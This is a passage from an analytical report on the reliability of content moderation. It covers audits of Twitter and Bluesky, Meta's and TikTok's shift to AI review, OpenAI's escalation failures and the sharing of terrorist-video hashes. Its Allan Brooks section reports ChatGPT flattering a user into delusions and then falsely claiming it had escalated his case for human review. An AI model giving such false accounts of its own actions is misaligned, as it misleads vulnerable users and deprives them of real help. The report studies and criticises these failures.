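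Many of the false alarms were insults that didn't target a protected group. These insults made up 38% of the tweets scoring in the top 0.5%. Other false alarms quoted hate speech or depended on context. The researchers also searched the full day of tweets for nine extremely explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all members of a group. Only five of the 90 matches were real hate speech. Presumably many of the others quoted or condemned the phrases.

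GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, achieved high recall only with very low precision. This is weak evidence about what language models can do now, because the prompt was short and had no training examples, and newer models may do better. The model was also instructed to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, which seems broader than the definition the annotators used, so some of its false alarms may have been correct under its instructions.

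### A simulated review queue

A classifier that ranks posts well can still be used to set the order in which people read them. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue in which moderators started with the tweets with the highest combined hate score and early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes). They took staffing figures from X's October 2023 report and assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech.

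With that many moderators, the queue would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages with staffing figures. Exposure would have fallen meaningfully for English, French and German users but hardly at all for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users. X had cut staff before it published these figures, so Twitter may have had more moderators in 2022.

The table shows what it would cost to do better in all eight languages, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

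| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators needed | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in English alone, with three reviewers per tweet, would cost 1.3% of the platform's revenue. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's global turnover, so Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of platforms' spending choices, not technical limits.

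That conclusion depends on what the simulation assumes about reviewers. Each one reads 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, which is at the upper end of the pace moderators have reported. Three people read each tweet independently, which is more than most platforms use, so the researchers call their staffing estimate an upper bound. But the costs include only wages, at rates as low as $4.53 an hour for Arabic.

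The simulation also assumes that reviewers catch every hateful tweet they open and deal with it before anyone else sees it. If each reviewer missed 30%, as in the worked example, and a majority of the three decided, they would together miss about 22% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The reported number of moderators would then prevent about 19% of exposure. No number of moderators could prevent 80% of exposure, because they would catch only 78% of the hate speech even if three of them reviewed every tweet on the service.

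Real reviewers might do worse than that. Only about 4.5% of the tweets in the top 3.2% of scores are hateful, and at that prevalence the error-minimising reviewer in the worked example caught 30% of the harm.

Ranking tweets by engagement makes sense for limiting exposure, since the top 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the early engagement with hate speech. But the ranking formula gives a score of zero to any tweet without early engagement, including two-thirds of the hateful ones. Ranking this way would be a poor method for finding someone planning an attack, because a threat that nobody has liked can still be serious.

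### What Bluesky labelled

Bluesky, a smaller social network, publishes a log of the labels its moderation service puts on posts. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected the labels on more than 10 million posts from 2025. Software applies some kinds of label within seconds. According to Bluesky's own report, staff apply the labels for threats, intolerance and rudeness by hand.

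Two of the researchers judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, and a third broke ties. The table shows how long some labels took to appear and how often the researchers agreed that the post was harmful.

| Label | Applied mainly by | Median time after posting | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Self-harm | Software | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
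| Threat | People | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | People | 13.0 days | 67% |
| Rude | People | 8.4 days | 51% |

The low figures for intolerance and rudeness don't prove that Bluesky's staff were careless, because most of those posts were replies, which the researchers read without the surrounding conversations. The staff may have seen the whole exchange. The delays for threats are more worrying, although they are measured from the time of posting and so include any time before someone reported the post.

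To estimate recall, the researchers also reviewed 1,000 posts drawn at random. They judged 27 to be harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of those, a recall of 22%. Because there were so few harmful posts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 41%.

All six harmful posts that Bluesky had labelled carried labels of the kind that software applies. The researchers found ten harmful posts of those kinds, so the software caught six out of ten. The other 17 harmful posts belonged to categories that people handle, and Bluesky had labelled none of them, though with so few posts the true recall could still be as high as about 16%. Singh and colleagues point out that moderators usually review only what users report or software flags, so the low recall probably reflects which posts reach them more than how well they judge those posts.

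The software had often partly recognised the harmful images it missed. Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled images that resembled labelled ones and found 36 harmful images that the software had passed. It had scored 22 of them at 0.55 or higher in a relevant category, but below the threshold. Bluesky could send images like these to a human reviewer, but this would lengthen the queue. The other 14 had high scores only in categories that Bluesky's rules did not use.

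### How often trained people agree

The Twitter audit provides rare evidence of how consistently people recognise harm when it is as uncommon as it is on a real service. Its annotators were native speakers with training and a written rulebook. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

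Simple percentages of agreement can hide a lot of inconsistency. The three annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but only because almost all tweets obviously aren't scams. Of 80,000 tweets, 955 were labeled scams by at least one annotator, and only 34 by all three.

The audit also allows a rough estimate of how much hate speech a single annotator missed. For 423 of the tweets ultimately labelled "hateful", Tonneau and colleagues report how many of the three annotators recognised each one. Only one annotator recognised 169 of these tweets, two recognised 151, and all three recognised 103. On average, an annotator therefore missed 39% of them.

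The true miss rate could be higher, because this count leaves out hateful tweets that all three annotators missed. It could also be lower, because the lead researcher settled the doubtful cases, and many of the "misses" may be tweets that an annotator reasonably considered offensive but not hateful.

The researchers also tested these annotators by hiding four known examples, two of them hateful, in every batch of 2,500 tweets. Anyone who missed one had to redo the whole batch, and everyone eventually passed. Yet they still missed much of the real hate speech, which supports the earlier suspicion that known cases are easier to spot than the ones reviewers miss.

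Singh's team agreed much more often, with a kappa of 0.80. But they only had to sort posts into safe and unsafe, and half of the posts already had a label from Bluesky, so harm was common and often blatant.

### Why an error rate needs a right answer

A measured miss rate is only as accurate as the verdicts that a company checks its reviewers against. Suppose an auditor rechecks the whole queue in the worked example. Like the reviewer, the auditor catches 70% of the harmful items and misjudges 7% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. The auditor calls 1,329 items harmful, more than half of them wrongly. The reviewer has dismissed 63% of those, so the company records a miss rate of 63% when the real one is 30%. If the auditor and the reviewer instead make all the same mistakes, the company records a miss rate of zero.

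A company can improve the reference verdicts by using more people, or better ones, and by giving them the full context. But for some content, there is no right answer until someone with authority decides what the rule means. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a video that Meta had to judge in 2023, in which a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be hanged for their part in a political crisis. Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement. Two reviewers then looked at it and disagreed about whether it broke the rules.

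Meta's policy and subject experts ruled that the video could stay, and the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, agreed. By that standard, one reviewer raised a false alarm. If the experts had ruled the other way, the same decisions would have counted as a miss by the other reviewer. Escalation worked well here, but it happened because the video was popular and two reviewers disagreed about it. If only one of them had reviewed it, the outcome would have depended on which one.

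### Appeals and transparency reports

Appeals lead to a second review of some decisions, mostly those to remove or restrict content. Bluesky has a label for drawn or animated sexual art, which it put on about 135,000 of the posts in the audit. In a 2024 report, Bluesky said moderators mainly applied this label when users appealed because software had mistaken their art for something more explicit. If that was still true in 2025, people corrected the software many times. But in its report for 2025, Bluesky said people applied none of these labels by hand. A reversal rate can't be calculated from these figures because the number of unsuccessful appeals is also missing.

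Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The denominator includes the vast majority of posts that nobody ever considered removing, so the figure doesn't show what share of Meta's removals were mistakes. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1% would be 100 million mistaken removals. The figure also leaves out harmful content that Meta failed to remove.

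The same report gives better evidence about reviewers in its estimates of how common rule-breaking content is, which Meta makes by having people label samples. Its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about 50% in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. If the new labels are right and users were posting much the same things as before, reviewers had previously been missing between about a fifth and nearly half of this content. The new training might instead have made them too strict.

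The accuracy figures the EU requires don't show how reliable human reviewers are, because they cover automated removals, and the first ones were too inconsistent to compare. The EU also keeps a public database of platforms' reasons for their decisions, but Singh and colleagues note that the most common entry is an uninformative "other violation" of the platform's terms.

### Replacing reviewers with language models

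The largest platforms have been replacing human reviewers while researchers have been trying to measure their reliability. In May 2025 Meta reported that language models were outperforming people in "select policy areas", according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). Meta had also begun using the models to remove posts from the review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. Harmful posts then make up a larger share of the queue, but no reviewer sees those that the model wrongly clears.

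In March, Meta (2026) announced a phased move to AI enforcement that it expected to take a few years. It expected the change to include repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta planned to rely less on outside contractors, including people working for companies such as Accenture.

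By June, AI was handling half of Meta's review tasks, and the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the 90% target applies only to some types of content. Both accounts draw on the Financial Times, which expected the shift to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites quality instead.

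Meta said that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more actual violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes the full statement in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that "skeleton teams" now do the moderation work and that some have lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One Meta employee told the Guardian that human reviewers were "kind of essential for making these nuanced decisions". Others said that the software removes legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

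The outside group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the 2025 monthly rate. But the group can only count cases it hears about, and more people may have contacted it as the issue got attention. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes.

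Meta and its employees could both be right. If 80% of human reviewers' mistakes were in English, and the new systems made 20% fewer mistakes in English but 15% more in every other language, mistakes would fall by exactly 13% overall, but someone working on Turkish or Amharic would see the service getting worse. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plans could bring significant benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, but were "not without risk".

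Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the test. It hasn't said how many items the test covered, in which languages or under which rules. It hasn't given the error rates, so 13% fewer mistakes could mean the rate fell from 2% to 1.7% or from 30% to 26%. It also hasn't explained who decided which verdicts were correct, whether the human reviewers had as much time and context as usual, or whether "mistakes" includes misses.

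The claim of 10% more violations has the same problem. If reviewers catch 630 of the 900 harmful items in the worked example's queue, a system that finds 10% more catches 693 and still misses 207. If reviewers would have caught most of those 207, a company loses a lot by replacing them. With catch rates of 70% for people and 77% for software, the two together could catch between 77% and 100%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Meta's figures compare people with software but don't show how much people would add to the software.

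Tonneau and colleagues argue that moderation without human review leaves more hate speech online and removes more legitimate posts. Their evidence comes from public classifiers and one general-purpose model with a short prompt, and Meta's own systems may be considerably better. Outsiders will soon find this harder to check, because Meta has also started using AI to help measure how common rule-breaking content is. If the measuring software misses the same harmful posts as the software that removes content, the statistics won't include those posts.

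*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok also announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and says automated tools accounted for over 97% of them. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for the company for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software lets through.

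The 97% figure doesn't show whether TikTok can do without human moderators. The remaining 3% is still up to 5.6 million videos in three months, and it may include much of the content that is hardest for software. The automated share would also rise, to 98.5%, if moderators removed half as many videos and the software removed the same number as now.

### Decisions on record, misses off it

Most of these records leave out what the company overlooked, because it can count only what it removed. Twitter's last transparency report before the sale listed hate speech among the categories it acted on most. That may well have been accurate, but the audit found four-fifths of hateful tweets still online five months after they were posted. Meta reports that it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained, but that total doesn't show how many it missed.

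The audits by Tonneau's and Singh's teams count missed harm, but they start from content left online, so they can't distinguish harm that reviewers never saw from harm they misjudged. Telling the two apart would require a record of the items reviewers cleared. Even Bluesky's unusually open log doesn't include one, because dismissing a report produces no label to publish.

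## Cases in which AI companies' reviewers were involved

Lawsuits, journalists and one user who shared his chats have revealed a few cases in which an AI company's staff failed to step in or did too little. These cases show how escalation can fail, but not how often it does. All of them concern OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is the leading consumer chatbot, so they are weak evidence about other companies.

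### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Canada, over conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it, but the company didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 11 to 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself.

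OpenAI doesn't dispute this outline. It says the case did not meet its internal threshold for notifying the authorities, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The company has also confirmed that it found the attacker's second account only after her name became public.

The dispute is over how OpenAI decided not to call the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in September 2026. The province, citing whistleblowers and the Wall Street Journal, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders didn't act. It also alleges that OpenAI deactivated the account but didn't permanently block the user. Other lawsuits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected the recommendations. OpenAI denies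 this, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

The filter and the reviewers had identified a dangerous account among hundreds of millions, regardless of who made the decision, so this case would count as a success in a test of the reviewers' miss rate. More accurate reviewers wouldn't have changed the outcome, but better detection of the second account might have.

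OpenAI made the decision, which looks obviously wrong now, without knowing which of the users it banned would go on to hurt someone. The earlier reasoning about the harms of misses and false alarms applies here too. Suppose that one in 1,000 users whom OpenAI bans for violent conversations would later attack people, and that a report to the police would always prevent the attack. Reporting all 1,000 is right if an attack is at least 999 times as bad as an unnecessary report. If the police could prevent only one attack in five, an attack would have to be about 5,000 times as bad. Many people would still choose to report, given that eight victims died in Tumbler Ridge, but nobody outside the company knows the real proportions.

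Police visits can also end in death. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the death of Alex Taylor, who had told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood". His father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

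According to British Columbia's complaint, Altman apologised for not contacting the police and promised changes. Two months after the shooting, OpenAI published the community safety statement that sets out when staff notify the police. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said the company had taken no meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors and families. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so it now seems to report users fairly regularly, but there are no earlier figures for comparison.

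### A small team and a long queue

According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI's small review team can't keep up and reads the darkest chats "too late to help".

Even a slight shortage of reviewers eventually causes long delays. Suppose a team can review 1,000 conversations a day and the filter flags 1,100. After a month, 3,000 conversations are waiting. If the team reviews them in order of arrival, each new one waits about three days, and the wait keeps growing. If software puts the most urgent first, reviewers see those promptly but never get to about one in 11 of the total. A reviewer's miss rate wouldn't include these unreviewed conversations, although the result for a victim is the same as if a reviewer had missed them.

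In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026). It would take about 2,300 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes a week on one conversation from each of them. But a filter would have to find these users first, and one as accurate as the filter in the worked example would flag about 8.5 million users a week. Reviewing their conversations at the same rate would take about 35,000 reviewers.

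These figures are only a rough guide. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it detects such signs, and it warns that its estimate may change significantly. Most of these users also probably aren't planning to hurt anyone, so they wouldn't belong in the small team's queue.

### Allan Brooks and the false escalation

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to over a million words. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler analysed all of it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety.

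Adler later ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on the conversation, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. He told Nolan that the company had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was "over-validating" Brooks, but that their signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on users' chats at the time. Khaleej Times reports that OpenAI's investigators weren't yet searching conversations for psychological distress. A flag might therefore not have reached anyone.

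The test also can't show how useful the flags would have been to a reviewer, because Adler ran the classifiers on a conversation he already knew had gone wrong. ChatGPT was unusually flattering to users in general that spring, so the same classifiers might have flagged an enormous number of people who were in no danger. Combining the flags with time spent chatting could have made the review queue much shorter. Brooks spent 300 hours chatting during his delusions, which lasted around three weeks, an average of about 14 hours a day.

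When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". This was false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether software has flagged a conversation. Adler had found the claims so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left.

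A false promise of escalation can do more harm than a refusal, because users who think staff already have their case have less reason to contact them another way. Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team anyway and offered the full transcripts, although it is fairly rare for users to report their own private chats.

After some automated messages, Brooks got a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He answered that his was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked support to escalate it to the trust and safety or legal team. The next reply was a generic explanation of why users should approach ChatGPT critically. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and still saw no sign that his reports had reached anyone who could change things.

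OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. These changes may well help users like Brooks, but they don't address why support staff failed to pass on a detailed complaint. Adler sympathizes with support teams, which get a huge number of questions and have many staff who aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. Support staff were also probably seeing very few reports like this one among ordinary questions about settings, and people are most likely to overlook things they rarely see.

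### Alerts that parents didn't get

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be at serious risk. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that these alerts depend on both automated detection and trained reviewers. If a parent doesn't receive an alert when they should, either the automated detection or the reviewers could be at fault.

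The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the alerts with 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The system sent two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Neither alert was repeated when the testers continued with similar conversations. In separate tests on more than a dozen new accounts, testers talked about these subjects for up to an hour and triggered no alerts.

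OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. It also said that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours because it must verify the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert. This reply is weak if the three hours began when the testers asked for the link rather than when OpenAI finished its checks.

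The system produced two alerts from 450 prompts, but not every prompt called for an alert. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number. The threshold for offering such a resource is lower than for alerting a parent. One alert might also reasonably cover several prompts from the same teenager.

The hour-long conversations are harder to dismiss. If 13 accounts were working properly and each had one such conversation, the lack of alerts would mean, with 95% confidence, that the system sends an alert in fewer than about 21% of such conversations. This estimate depends on the accounts having been active, which OpenAI disputes.

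A second nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reported in November that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all of the group's tests with simulated children, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Slow linking probably doesn't fully explain these failures, unless the group's accounts were also too new. Neither nonprofit's result shows whether a reviewer read the conversations.

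### Why failures become public and successes don't

The table sorts these cases by whether the harm went unseen, was misjudged, or was recognised and left alone.

| What went wrong | Probable failure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI didn't report the first Tumbler Ridge account | Recognised, not acted on | Leaders may have sincerely judged the risk to be low |
| OpenAI didn't find the attacker's second account | Unseen | Little, since OpenAI has said so |
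| The small team fell behind | Unseen, or seen too late | How many dangerous chats were waiting |
| Nobody stepped in during Brooks's chats | Unseen | Whether any filter flagged them at the time |
| Support sent Brooks generic replies | Misjudged | Whether anyone read his messages properly |
| Parents got no alerts | Unseen or misjudged | Whether the accounts were active |

None of these cases clearly involves a trained safety reviewer reading a dangerous conversation and dismissing it as harmless, the kind of mistake that most of the experiments measure. This doesn't show that such mistakes are rare, because a dismissed conversation usually becomes public only if someone leaks the record or a court obtains it.

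Successes are even less visible. If a reviewer reports a user and the police prevent an attack, the company has good reasons not to publish a private conversation, and nobody can prove that the attack would have happened. If reviewers dealt correctly with 95 of 100 real plans for violence in a year, the public would hear about the five failures, just as it would if there had been only five plans and the reviewers had failed every time.

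The number of lawsuits doesn't show how many cases involved reviewers. By September 2026, OpenAI faced over 50 consumer harm and wrongful death suits (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). Thirty were new suits over Tumbler Ridge, so if the total was below 60, a single decision about one account led to more than half of them. The Human Line, a support group, has collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies linked to various companies' chatbots, but its count doesn't show how many of those conversations a reviewer saw.

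OpenAI's referral count has the opposite problem, since it includes only cases in which the company acted and not the total number of accounts reviewed. The estimate of 560,000 users in possible distress can't be used as that total, because it covers a different kind of harm and doesn't show how many chats human reviewers read.

Cancer registries reveal many of the tumours that radiologists miss, and investigators could collect similar records on violent attacks. After every serious attack, they could ask the large AI companies whether the attacker had an account, whether a filter flagged it, whether a person reviewed it and whether anyone told the police. Fifty such cases would give a rough idea of where escalation usually fails. The sample would still make reviewers look less reliable than they are, because it would leave out attacks that a referral had prevented.

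## Whether escalation can catch deliberate evasion at scale

Filter evasion means deliberately altering content or behaviour so that the filter doesn't flag it. When it succeeds, reviewers who see only flagged items can't catch it, however good they are. An inquiry after an attack might find that no filter had ever flagged the attacker's account, sometimes because the attacker had worked to avoid being flagged.

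Suppose the people behind 500 of the 1,000 harmful items in the worked example learn to evade the filter. The filter still flags 90% of the other 500, and the reviewers still catch 70% of those, or 315. The reviewers' miss rate hasn't changed, but the service now catches 31.5% of the harm instead of 63%. The result could be worse, because harmful items now make up only 4.3% of the queue. At that prevalence, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who tried to make as few errors as possible would catch 29% of the flagged harm, down from 42%.

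So people can find successful evasion only by routes that don't depend on the filter's score.

### Reports, tips and random samples

User reports depend on viewers objecting to what they see. When the Christchurch mosque gunman streamed his attack on Facebook, fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast and none of them reported it, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook fast-tracked reports about live videos, but once a broadcast was over it did so only for reports of suicide. The user who reported the video had chosen a different reason, so the report didn't get priority. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police.

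A report also has to reach someone who judges it correctly. Hatewatch, a project of the US civil rights group SPLC, reported videos of mass murder to X. The company replied that the videos didn't break its rules, then removed them after Hatewatch asked for comment on an article. It isn't clear whether a person or software made the first decision.

Outside organisations can often see part of the harm that the company can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to its targets. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. A translated love letter looks harmless in ChatGPT, but on a messaging service it may be one of hundreds from an account that people have complained about. Some tips cover many posts at once. Europol's referral unit led an action against 14,200 posts linked to Iran's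 Revolutionary Guard, according to Albanian Daily News' *EU Targets Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Propaganda Ecosystem in an Online Crackdown*.

Random sampling helps here because an evader can't lower the chance of being picked. It is close to useless against one person planning an attack, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but it works better as a campaign grows. Suppose software posts 600 altered copies of a banned video every hour on a service that carries a million other posts a day. The copies make up 1.4% of new posts, so one employee reading 50 random posts an hour would find a copy after about an hour and a half on average.

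Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as ways of finding misuse of its Claude models. Random sampling isn't on the list, although another team may do it. The company would have good reason to be reluctant to sample private chats, because it would mean reading a great many innocent ones.

### From one account to a network

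Once one account is discovered, an investigator can look for connected accounts, including those no filter flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an unusually clear example. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign.

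OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the status report and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, many from accounts created in late October 2025. They also found a reworded hashtag with the same memes, and a YouTube channel that had used both versions. One X account that had posted the original hashtag had also attacked a Chinese dissident and a human rights group ten months earlier. None of these posts appeared to have been written with ChatGPT, so a filter on ChatGPT could not have flagged them.

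In another case, investigators linked two groups of accounts they had identified separately. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a set of ChatGPT accounts whose output appeared on X, and a group of X accounts spreading false claims about a ChatGPT data breach. OpenAI concluded that the two were probably parts of one network, because accounts making the false claims had reposted text from the ChatGPT accounts. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them independently.

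Weak clues can be more informative in combination. *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a set of accounts that used ChatGPT in Chinese, during mainland business hours, for related surveillance work. Millions of innocent people use Chinese during those hours, so an investigator who relied on language and timing alone would ban many of them. The June 2026 investigation also found images suggesting a link to an older operation, but OpenAI judged the overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

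These reports describe only networks that a company found. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) covers a selection of the activity that OpenAI banned, which the company calls "a limited snapshot". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the company's most notable and novel cases, which Anthropic warns aren't typical. For a separate study of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking, Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. Published case studies could look much the same whether a company finds 90% of networks or 1%.

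The Takaichi case does provide some evidence from the operation's side. The user said social media platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. That suggests the platforms were catching a good deal, but recall can't be calculated without the total number of accounts. The user also described a campaign to spread false news of a dissident's death, which matches posts from August 2023. If the user was telling the truth, the wider operation had been running for at least two years.

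### Christchurch and its 800 variants

The Christchurch video spread in altered copies, some of them made to get past Facebook's software. Facebook's classifiers missed the original, which wasn't made to evade them. According to Rosen, they had been trained on too few similar examples.

After removing the original video, Facebook hashed it so that software could detect and remove visually similar copies (Sonderby, 2019, *Update on New Zealand*). Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. Software blocked 80% of them at upload, and Facebook removed the other 300,000 after people had posted them.

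A core group kept uploading edited versions of the video designed to defeat detection. Many other people made copies harder to detect without meaning to, for example by filming a screen with a phone, and some websites re-cut the video for their own pages. Facebook eventually blocked more than 800 visually distinct variants. When the picture had changed too much for the software to recognise, Facebook tried matching the soundtrack. It also shared the variants with other companies.

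The police gave Facebook the lead that brought down the original, and software then did most of the blocking. Neither Rosen nor Sonderby says how many variants human reviewers identified. If a person had needed to confirm all 800, one reviewer could have done it in about eight hours at 100 items an hour, the pace assumed in the Twitter simulation. Each decision would have covered an average of about 1,900 copies.

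Copies were turning up at an average of 17 a second. Reviewing all of them at the same pace would have taken each of Facebook's roughly 15,000 reviewers an hour, which is a lot of work but feasible. However, the reviewers could not have found the copies among everything else on Facebook without software.

### Shared fingerprints since then

Facebook shared its variants through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that had 39 members at the end of 2025. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), a company that finds a terrorist video turns it into a hash and adds the hash to a common database. When someone uploads a matching file to another member's service, software there can send it to a human reviewer. The match doesn't automatically remove the file, and that company decides what to do under its own rules.

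By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, and 90,772 of the hashes related to Christchurch. The system can spread incorrect labels as well as correct ones. Members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, though nearly all of it agreed with the original label. X, a founding member, left the organisation in 2025.

Removing a livestream quickly doesn't necessarily stop copies from spreading. When a gunman streamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, Twitch removed the stream in under two minutes, but versions still spread quickly to other platforms, according to Fortune (2022).

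The closest recent case to Christchurch is the attack on the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, in which two teenagers killed three people. They appear to have called themselves "sons" of the Christchurch gunman. They showed the attack to at least three people on a private Signal video call, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. One viewer urged another to have someone call the police, but it isn't clear whether anyone did. Signal encrypts its calls, so no moderator could have watched. A recording later circulated on other sites, including gore sites whose operators probably don't want to block it.

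Police received the first reports of a gunman at about 11:42 a.m. on 18 May, according to the San Diego Police Department. About 21 hours later, GIFCT activated its protocol for sharing hashes of the attackers' footage, and members added around 110 distinct items over the next 46 hours (GIFCT, 2026). Members had been exchanging information before the activation, and some may already have been blocking copies on their own services, so 21 hours probably overstates the delay.

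Other attacks have produced far more variants. After one in Moscow Oblast in December 2025, members added about 6,681 distinct items in under 32 hours, or one every 17 seconds, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025). That is eight times Facebook's count for Christchurch, but the total includes images as well as videos and comes from several companies. GIFCT's summaries of the two recent attacks don't include the number of copies blocked, so their block rates can't be compared with Christchurch's 80%.

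GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists ten attacks in 2026, up to 10 November, that led members to share hashes of attackers' footage. The hash database can't identify footage of a new attack until somebody finds the first copy.

### A race between altering and blocking

The software described earlier posts 600 altered copies an hour. If all of them get past the filter, someone notices a copy after six hours, and reviewers take another hour to confirm it and turn it into a rule, 4,200 copies will be online by then. If the rule blocks 90% of later copies, it will stop 9,180 of the 10,200 that the software posts in the remaining 17 hours of the day.

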